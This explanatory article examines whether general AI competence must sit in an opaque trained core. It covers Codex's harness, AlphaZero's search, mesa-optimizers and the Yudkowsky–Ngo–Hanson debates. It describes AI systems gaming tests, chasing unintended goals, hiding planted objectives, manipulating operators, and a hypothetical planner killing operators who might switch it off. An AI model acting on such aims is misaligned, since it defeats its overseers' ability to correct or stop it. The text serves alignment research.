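# Whether general competence must reside in a learned, opaque core

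## What a learned core is and why its objective is unknown

AI safety researchers disagree about whether general competence, the ability to solve new problems across many fields, must reside in a learned, opaque core. Almost every capable AI system of the 2020s contains a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings are learned in training. Around the network is ordinary software that programmers wrote by hand. Some researchers hold that any system able to do transformative work (work that changes the world as much as an industrial revolution, such as automating most scientific research) must do its hardest thinking in one general trained component, and that nobody knows what that component aims at. They think the hand-written software does not reduce the danger of serious harm. Others reply that engineers can build general competence from limited parts with narrow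 jobs.

### Core and shell

A system's learned core is the trained component that handles the steps nobody knows how to write by hand. The shell is everything hand-written around it, such as search procedures, rules, checkers, prompts, tools, and memory. When the core is a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) and the system acts on a computer, engineers call the shell a harness.

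*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works, and Codex will serve as a running example. When a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands on the machine, another updates a written plan), a note of which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call in it. The same loop handles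 testing. The command runs the project's test suite, and fixed rules determine whether the code passes, regardless of what wrote it.

The border between core and shell is less clear for memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so past a certain length the Codex harness replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute. In an early version, the substitute was a summary that the model wrote, so the shell stored it but the core determined its content.

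OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness, so a patient reader can work out line by line what it does. No one can read the model this way because of how engineers make models.

### How training selects behaviour

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in a large language model. Engineers start with random weights and choose a score, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text or whether its code passes a test. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. Engineers don't write an aim into the network at any step. The score depends only on the output, so training favours any internal computation that produces high-scoring output.

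*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formalizes training as a search through a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of the weights, for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings θ₁ and θ₂ can both score well on that data and still act differently on other data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the network design and training method, and partly on luck, such as the random starting weights.

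Suppose the engineers training the coding agent reward the model whenever a test suite passes, and that on every training task only correct code passes. A model that aims to write correct code and a model that aims only to pass the tests would then earn identical rewards, so the engineers could not tell from the training scores which one they had. The two would behave differently once they worked on a project whose tests accept incorrect code. The unknown-objective problem is that a capable learned component may pursue an aim that its makers did not choose and cannot directly observe.

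A learned core is opaque in the sense that we can inspect its weights but cannot readily tell from them what it computes or what objective it has. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call current networks "effectively black boxes" and conclude that nobody can formally verify that they will behave as intended.

A learned core is opaque because it is trained, not because it is made of weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write the weights of a small network that plays the arcade game Breakout, without any training. Two language models then independently translated the network back into a short program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra's network uses about 4% of its weights,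 while a network trained on the same game uses nearly all of them and has parts whose individual functions are very hard to disentangle. The same group also had Astra audit trained models. In 10 of 10 runs, it picked out from raw weights a small language model that had been poisoned with a fault during training, but it never found what triggered the bad behaviour or described the behaviour.

Researchers can test explanations of a model's internal states more rigorously with more labour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates an internal feature that seems to represent Texas and then answers "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".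 This was a real test of the explanation because a wrong one would have failed it. But it took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt, and Šekrst and Geld judge that the method does not scale. They also examine less laborious methods that turn internal states into readable English. These methods check only that the English holds enough information to reconstruct the state, and a sentence can pass that check while misdescribing what the state does.

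*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for planted aims. Researchers trained small add-ons that gave two language models hidden objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. Damping the internal directions associated with an objective reduced its expression from 100% of audit prompts to zero. But the researchers knew what they had planted and which prompts brought it out, and nobody knows either of these things about an aim that arose by accident. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B with no planted objective answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective.

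### Mesa-optimizers and goal misgeneralization

Much of the vocabulary for these worries comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its score the base objective.

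Gradient descent sometimes finds a network that itself runs a search. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective. Our coding model would be a mesa-optimizer if it internally considered several possible patches, predicted the result of each and picked the one that did best by some measure of its own. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores in training. Many networks have no mesa-objective because they have learned only reflexes and run no search.

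When should training produce a searcher? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization power in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need their own policy, and f(x) is what it costs in training to build a network that can do x bits of searching by itself. What remains of the training budget must stretch over all N situations, while the network can aim its own search wholly at the situation in front of it. Each situation therefore receives

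(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Maximising this over x gives a simple rule: one more bit of inner search pays for itself as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training. In a narrow environment it is cheaper to drill in the right responses, and in a very varied one it is cheaper to build a searcher. The model leans on assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues themselves call questionable, and they described the real conditions for mesa-optimization as very poorly understood. Still, it gives a reason to expect inner search in exactly the systems that people want for general work.

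Goal misgeneralization is defined by an agent's behaviour, and experimenters have shown it many times. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for cases where a trained agent still acts capably in a new environment but does badly because it appears to optimize something other than the reward it trained on. The paper's best-known case uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent dodged as skilfully as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

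The reward was correct throughout, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. This differs from what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls "goal misspecification", which is training on an objective that does not capture what people want. The failure can also be hard to see from a score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, though designers have to think of the relevant variation first.

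Language models can go wrong in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. When the options were shuffled at test time, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the correct number in writing and then chose A anyway. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this failure, so such training does not always cause it, though the experimenters could not have predicted it from model size alone.

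None of these results shows a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both an inner search for the right-hand edge and a strong habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require the network to represent a goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, they showed Gopher, a large language model, ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. They describe this as pursuing the goal of querying the user at least once. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but showing that Gopher had a goal would take much more evidence.

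### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about learned cores often conflate three questions: where a system's competence is located, whether the part that holds it is general, and whether that part has an aim of its own. Each question needs separate evidence, and the argument that hard thinking must happen in one general learned part depends on particular answers to all three.

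All of the CoinRun agent's skill sits in the trained network, since it has hardly any shell. That network is not remotely general, yet it behaves as if it had a goal its makers did not intend, so narrowness alone does not prevent unintended goals. Competence and aim can even vary independently inside one system. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that rates those outcomes. Improving the predictor makes the agent more capable. If the rating part is biased, the same improvement makes the agent pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

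Generality also does not settle whether a component has a goal. A component might answer questions in every field without consistently choosing its outputs by whether they bring about some favoured state of the world, which is roughly Ngo and colleagues' test for an internally represented goal. The toy model above suggests that breadth and inner search tend to go together, but people on both sides of the dispute sometimes argue as if one entailed the other.

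### Ablation and its limits

Ablation is a fairly direct way to test where a system's competence resides. An experimenter removes or replaces one part, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures the change in performance. With the coding agent, the experimenter could keep the harness and substitute a weaker model, or keep the model and remove the plan tool, the stored notes or the ability to run tests. A large drop in performance means that the system relied on the part that was removed or replaced.

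An ablation shows whether a system relies on a component with its current core, and the result can change when the core does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from the company's own harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added code that cleared its context. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this problem, and the added code was "dead weight". Ablating that code would have shown it to be useful with Sonnet 4.5 and useless with Opus 4.5.

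The choice of tasks matters even more. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a programmer could replace the search in a tic-tac-toe program with a table of rules and lose nothing. That doesn't make search dispensable in chess. Results from Goworek and colleagues show that how necessary training looks also depends on the task. In Breakout, a few rules (track the ball, move under it) play well, and the networks that Astra wrote without training scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. When the researchers asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules, its networks averaged 50%, against 97% for a trained network of the same design.

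An average over many tasks can hide this difference. Suppose the coding agent solves 60 of 100 problems with its full model and 55 with a much weaker one. If the five extra problems are the only hard ones it solved, then it solved no hard problems with the weaker model, but the totals show only a modest gap. Parts of the shell can likewise seem to contribute nothing on short tasks and matter a great deal on long ones. Since the dispute is about transformative work, the ablations that matter are those on the hardest tasks a system can do, and even these leave open what happens on harder tasks that no system has yet managed.

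## The argument that hard thinking must sit in one general learned part

Some researchers think they know what ablations on the hardest tasks would find, namely one general learned component that does all the difficult thinking. Their argument has five steps:

1. Transformative work contains steps that nobody can specify in advance.
2. Programmers cannot write those steps by hand, and they cannot split them into pieces that are each narrow.
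3. So a general learned component must do them.
4. Training leaves that component's aim unknown.
5. A shell constrains the component's outputs but not its aim.

If all five hold, every system able to do transformative work contains a capable component with an unknown aim, however carefully engineers build the software around it. The numbering is a reconstruction, because proponents have argued for the parts of this view in different places, mostly blog posts and chat logs, often in reply to someone else's plan.

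### Soares's dilemma

The shortest version of this argument comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In July 2022, he published his reactions to several plans for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. One plan was Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into many separate services, each with a limited job. Soares thinks that either the services "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and are irrelevant, or one of them has enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem by itself.

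Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with four services, one each for writing functions, writing tests, reading error messages and choosing the overall design. If Soares is right, either the four together cannot build anything that requires a really new idea, or one of them (probably the one that chooses the design) has become a general thinker and is as hard to align as the original agent.

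Soares expects the dilemma to hold but offers little argument for it in that post. He never defines "the heart of intelligence". He also warns that he is answering imagined versions of other researchers and has probably misunderstood some of them, so the post is a poor guide to what Drexler thinks.

Later in the same post, Soares gives Drexler a different answer. Drexler had suggested that the separate components communicate in a language expressive enough to make them useful but not enough to make them dangerous. Soares replied that somebody else's undivided system would improve rapidly and end the world before people working with divided systems could save it. This objection is about speed, so someone could accept it and still think that limited parts can do transformative work, only too slowly to prevent that outcome.

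### Deep and shallow patterns

A year earlier, in September 2021, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a reason for thinking that limited parts won't be enough. He and Richard Ngo, who later co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued about it in two long sessions on Discord, with Soares moderating. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one point as his main idea, since he was mostly responding to Ngo's doubts.

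Yudkowsky distinguished shallow problem-solving patterns from deep ones. A shallow pattern is something like a memorized trick that works on cases close to the training data, while a deep pattern carries over to very different problems. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, consisted of an enormous number of shallow patterns. The two men roughly agreed that a system's patterns are shallow if it fails on an example slightly outside its training data.

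Hard problems contain many subproblems. Training could find a separate trick for each, or a few patterns that fit together and solve all of them. Yudkowsky expects many training methods to find the shared patterns before they find all the separate tricks. Shared patterns also work on problems that nobody trained the system on. He argued that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also have the basic ability to drive blue ones. His main evidence is human beings. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the abilities they gained that way later turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering, which evolution had never rewarded.

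This is a claim about what happens by default. Yudkowsky corrected Ngo several times for writing that an AI "will need" some property, because he thinks few properties are necessary in every possible design. In his view, a team that really understood minds could build an AI driver that was helpless in a blue car. He doubts that anyone will know how to do this before easier methods produce something dangerous. So "must" in step 3 overstates his position.

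Ngo accepted much of this but disputed how closely the abilities are linked. He pointed out that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly pursuing goals. He also thought humans were a misleading example. Our ancestors had to survive all day in a dangerous environment, and each child had to relearn what its parents knew, because genes can pass on only so much. Both pressures favour creatures that pursue goals and adapt quickly, and neither applies to a network trained on mathematics or science. He therefore expected a long period in which AI systems understand the world better than people do without being much inclined to act on it, and he hoped people could use such systems for alignment research.

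Each man also thought the other's intuitions had a predictable bias. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what mathematics and toolmaking have in common will think the two abilities are easier to separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that anything that can see can also hear.

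They came closest to agreement on formal mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible, though not certain, that a shallow system could prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It would need a vast memory for patterns in proofs and a very deep search, directed by an outer framework like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. That framework would supply much of the competence. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if one machine-readable proof could save the world.

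Yudkowsky thought science was harder for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the answer, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means planning actions for their effects. Ngo objected that these requirements come in degrees, and that a system analysing results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran needs far less of them than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system would be meaningfully less dangerous, but he could not think of a way to save the world with it.

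### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky on related ground long before. The two debated "foom", a nickname for the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the book that collects the posts, opens with a piece by Hanson about companies that make tools. He also uses tools as his model of the mind.

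The research group AI Impacts later interviewed Hanson and reported that he thinks intelligence consists mainly of having many tools, none of them fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. He expects intelligence to resemble organisms and industrial economies, which improve through many small changes, more than academic fields, which can often be reduced to a few simple principles. He also thinks that human culture and language came from several modest improvements to the brain, and that no clear difference in design separates humans from other primates. In a grant proposal, Hanson distinguished between AI that comes from a relatively steady accumulation of software tools and AI that comes from a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

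In 2008 Hanson's example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to build AI from a huge database of logically connected facts. According to MinibearRex's summary of the post in *Seq Rerun I Heart CYC*, Hanson found it plausible that researchers overrate architecture and that at some point somebody has to supply the content. Cyc is close to a pure shell, since people wrote down its knowledge by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, lists whether Cyc was promising as one of the easy questions to score, and says Yudkowsky took the side that it was not.

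The next big piece of evidence was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky 2017) notes that its design was simpler than that of earlier versions, which used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned by playing against itself, and was superhuman after three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the post that one could say much the same of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple, standard network design with a great deal of computing power beat more specialized programs. Because Go is only one game, even a very strong Go program shows little about how complicated a broadly capable system has to be. GPT-3 is better evidence because it was broad, and Ngo also thought it favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson.

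Hanson was wrong to have hopes for Cyc, and a comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also argues that his view implied separate custom engineering for each skill. The review warns that people misremember what both men claimed. A network with a simple design can also contain many special-purpose tools, learned from its training data. Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a mass of shallow patterns that interact is close to Hanson's picture of intelligence. On that reading, Hanson was wrong about who would supply the content but may still be right about what intelligence consists of. This doesn't help anyone who wants a readable system, though, because the tools are now inside the weights.

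In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that large single innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance would change his mind, in particular evidence of important design differences between human and primate brains.

### Danger in the search for plans

In the second session of the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky placed the danger in the search for plans rather than in a component's aim. He said that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, whatever carries it out. He asked readers to imagine a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or wishes, but some of its outputs would still kill its makers if they might otherwise switch it off, because more paperclips exist in the futures where they can't.

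Ngo proposed a safer alternative: a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, writes a plan for reaching the goal, and never acts. He argued that it would reason about how to achieve goals without having any of its own. Yudkowsky thought it might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but called it "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous kind, because a user could enter the actual world as the hypothetical one. He didn't think having people carry out the plan would help much either. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes little difference whether the AI or a person emails the design to a laboratory.

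Yudkowsky argued that a machine limited to short, high-level plans would still be dangerous if its plans were useful. He said he could easily write a safe program that prints a request for Ngo to go and save the world, but it would be useless because finding that plan takes no work. A useful plan is one that people could not find themselves. To find it, a system has to understand many complicated facts and steer through them, and he thinks the danger lies in that process.

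In his notes on the dialogue, Soares restated the point using the example of a plan for founding a startup that works almost every time, whatever competitors do. Such a plan must include ways to notice obstacles and get back on course. A person who tries to stop or redirect the plan is another obstacle, so it is strange for people to want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them.

Ngo did not think this settled what the first systems slightly beyond human ability would be like. He asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that for a system designing nanotechnology, 1% spent on how to kill its operators would be lethal. More broadly, Ngo thought Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much. Humans are the most capable planners we know, and they deviate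 from pure goal pursuit in many ways that depend on how they were raised. Yudkowsky thought these deviations already begin to shrink at the level of Einstein or von Neumann.

If Yudkowsky is right about this, it matters less where a system's competence sits, because a hand-written search of the same strength would produce the same plans as a learned one. But programmers can at least read the objective of a search they wrote themselves, even if it is a bad one (goal misspecification). Yudkowsky said that danger might arrive more slowly in a system where a shallow network only recognizes patterns and the search happens outside it, but he insisted that this was no general recipe for safety.

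### Which steps an observation could overturn

Steps 1, 4 and both halves of step 2 are claims about the world. Step 3 is an inference, and step 5 is close to a definition.

Step 1 looks secure because much of research is finding out what to do next. To refute it, someone would have to write a complete procedure for something like inventing a new class of drugs, one that staff or ordinary software could follow to the end without improvising.

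The first half of step 2, that programmers cannot write the difficult steps by hand, has also held up well. Cyc's failure supports it, and a hand-written system that matched language models across many fields would count against it. But language models can now write software and even, in the Breakout experiment, the weights of a working network. If a model can write readable code for steps that no person could program, the general component is needed to design the system but not to run it.

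The argument rests mostly on the second half of step 2, the claim that nobody can split the difficult steps into narrow pieces. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts somewhat against this claim. In 2008, some people doubted that even a superintelligence could solve that problem, but a narrow learned system largely did. Yudkowsky said he could not have predicted that this would be possible in 2021 without human-level general intelligence. Much stronger evidence against the argument would be a system that solves new problems across many fields although each of its parts fails outside its own field. The part that divides up the work would have to be narrow too, because a general model that decides how to split each problem may be doing the hard thinking itself.

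Defenders of this step can also protect it too easily. When a narrow program succeeds at a task, they can say the task did not need the core of intelligence, and they could dismiss chess, Go and protein folding this way. Naming the tasks beforehand would prevent this, and Yudkowsky did name one. He said that if designing molecular machines were no different in kind from predicting protein shapes, a successor to AlphaFold could perhaps do it as safely as AlphaFold 2 did its job. He thinks it is different in kind. He also suspected in 2021 that adding layers to GPT-3 would not be enough to produce general intelligence. Companies have since built far more capable systems on language models, but they also changed how they train them, so these systems are not a clean test of his suspicion.

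Step 3 does not quite follow from the first two. People can also do steps that nobody can specify in advance, and Ngo observed that human help might let less general AIs achieve much more than they could alone. So the inference only works for systems that operate without such help. Ruling out a combination of people and less general AIs requires Soares's other argument, that it would be too slow.

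There is good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended, and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a simple example. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares goes further and writes that aiming a general AI at anything looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. Ngo was more hopeful and thought that rewarding a system for obedience on a large amount of data might make obedience about as strong in it as the survival instinct is in humans. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as our instinct to maximize the number of our genes in later generations. Evolution selected for that but gave us other drives that were only correlated with it. To overturn step 4, researchers would need a method that can read a model's aims when nobody has planted any, and that correctly predicts from them what the model does in new situations.

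Step 4 also doesn't imply danger on its own, though people often take it to. That conclusion requires two further assumptions, that the component has an aim at all and that most aims it might have would lead it to do harm once it is capable enough.

Step 5 is true by definition as long as the weights stay fixed, since code that filters outputs doesn't change weights. But engineers can also train the model on the shell's results, as when they reward a coding model for passing tests, and then the shell affects what the model learns to aim at. Constraining outputs may also be enough for some jobs, such as finding a machine-readable proof, which is either valid or not. Even there, Yudkowsky added that he would not know how to build the system that finds the proof without killing everybody.

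### Several general parts

Soares's dilemma still applies if the difficult thinking is spread over several general components, because a single service with too much general intelligence is enough to create it. Step 4 applies to each component separately. If the components are copies of one model, they also share its weights and therefore whatever aim it has.

The arrangement around the components does change how much one component can do without the others. If engineers train the components separately, their aims may differ, and one component may expose another that misbehaves. Whether the arrangement leaves the danger unchanged then depends on whether the components would cooperate against their users, and none of the five steps bears on this.

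Components of intermediate breadth are a bigger problem for the argument. The dilemma covers only services too weak to matter and a service as hard to align as a complete general AI. Ngo had in mind an intermediate case, a system that understands mathematics and perhaps a few sciences better than any human but understands little else. Twenty such components, each covering a whole field, might together do transformative work. Yudkowsky replies, with his example of the red and blue cars, that people divide problems into fields but the methods training finds need not follow those divisions.

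Researchers can test this argument by checking whether a component's limits hold. Ngo suggested that an AI scientist might work well for hours or days but lose track of its work after a week, because nobody had trained it on longer tasks. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually.

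## Search written by hand around a learned evaluator

Board games are the most favourable setting for hand-written search, because programmers can write down both the search and the objective. AlphaZero is the standard example. DeepMind developed the method for Go, in AlphaGo Zero, and then applied it to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The learned core is a single neural network, and the shell around it consists of a search procedure and the rules of the game, which explicitly define what counts as a win.

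### One simulation

The search procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions that could arise from the current one, and it extends the tree by repeating a short routine called a simulation. For each legal move a in a position s, the program stores N(s,a), the number of simulations that have tried the move, and Q(s,a), their average result. It also stores P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move at first sight. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a simulation in AlphaGo Zero:

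1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s)/(1 + N(s,a)), until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any move in s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rated highly and the search has rarely tried.
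2. The program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The network returns a probability for each legal move, which the program stores as P, and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
3. The program carries v back along the path it took. It adds one to N for every move on the path and recalculates Q as the average of all the estimates found beyond that move, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

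In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. To play as strongly as possible, it chose the move the search had tried most often.

Only when a simulation reaches a finished game does this routine use the actual result, given by the rules, instead of the network's estimate. Early in a game of Go, simulations stop far short of the end, so the program looks for the move with the best average of the network's estimates.

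Winning also shapes those estimates during training. The program plays games against itself, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network so that v moves closer to the actual result z, and its move probabilities p move closer to π, the probabilities that the search arrived at. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity it reduces is

(z − v)² − π·log p

So the hand-written objective influences most moves only indirectly, through what the network learned from earlier games.

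### One wrong estimate

Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, with true values of 0.6 and 0.2. The network gives each move a probability of 0.5, c is 1, and the search begins by trying each move once. If the network estimates these values correctly, the search soon concentrates on A.

Now suppose the network rates the position right after A at −0.6 but rates every later position correctly. On the third simulation, A scores −0.6 + 0.5·√2/2, or about −0.25, and B scores 0.2 + 0.5·√2/2, or about 0.55, so the program tries B again and keeps doing so. The table shows how often the search has tried each move in this case, in the correct case, and in a case where the network rates every position after A at −0.6.

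| Network's estimates | Tries of A and B after 8 simulations | Tries of A and B after 27 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 6 and 2 | 23 and 4 |
| First position after A wrong | 1 and 7 | 14 and 13 |
| Every position after A wrong | 1 and 7 | 2 and 25 |

With eight simulations, a single wrong number makes the program play B. With more, the search recovers, because the second term of the formula grows for neglected moves. The program returns to A on the fifteenth simulation, finds good positions further on, and has tried A more often than B by the twenty-seventh. In the last row, it returns to A and finds another bad estimate. More searching can correct an isolated mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that the network makes about a whole kind of position unless the tree reaches finished games.

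### How much the search adds

Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo Zero loses without its search. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. The full system scored 5,185. The raw network, which plays the move it gives the highest probability, scored 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 against the raw network winning a game.

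The raw network still rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same games and put each inside the same search. A newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and merging the separate move-choosing and position-judging networks added about 600 more. Earlier Go programs that combined tree search with hand-written knowledge had only reached strong amateur level.

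The ablation also understates what the search contributed, because the raw network had learned by imitating the search and kept what it learned when the search was removed at play time.

In chess, better estimates have made up for much less searching. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Stockfish has since adopted a small, fast network, so both leading designs now put hand-written search around a learned evaluator. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

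*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared chess programs with and without search in one tournament. The programs' ratings can be compared with each other but not with the ones above.

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network rates the position after each legal move | Network with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
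| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The search added more than 400 points to each program, even compared with using its network to look one move ahead. But Leela's network looking one move ahead came within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full search, so a better core can replace most of the gain from this amount of search.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 270 million weights on about 15 billion evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching. The network played without search and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they call grandmaster level. In the tournament against other programs, its rating was 2,299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

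Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify calling these networks "grandmaster", because online ratings run well above ratings from ordinary tournaments and nobody had tested the networks in games with long thinking times. They tried to improve a network from the Leela project by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play. An ablation that measured only puzzles would therefore be misleading about where playing strength comes from.

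### Look-ahead inside the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hand-written search might make it less useful for a network to learn its own search, because the more optimizing the hand-written code does, the less the network has to do. They also thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when it plays without its hand-written search. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller version did not, because these were likely to require looking ahead. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network finds the knight move by foreseeing the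 checkmate, its internal state should contain something about h4 before any piece has moved there.

They looked for this in three ways. First, they replaced the network's internal state at one square with the state from a slightly altered position. Replacing the state in a middle layer at the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) typically had a large effect, enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the square of the first move and the square that differed between the two positions.

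Next they examined the roughly 1.5 million attention weights, which control how information moves between squares. In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing a single weight had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. That weight carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Finally, they trained a simple probe to read the player's second move from the network's internal state. It was right 92% of the time, versus 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

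This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in hard positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which is what people usually mean by search. Cruz (2025) followed up in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found evidence that the network does consider several lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

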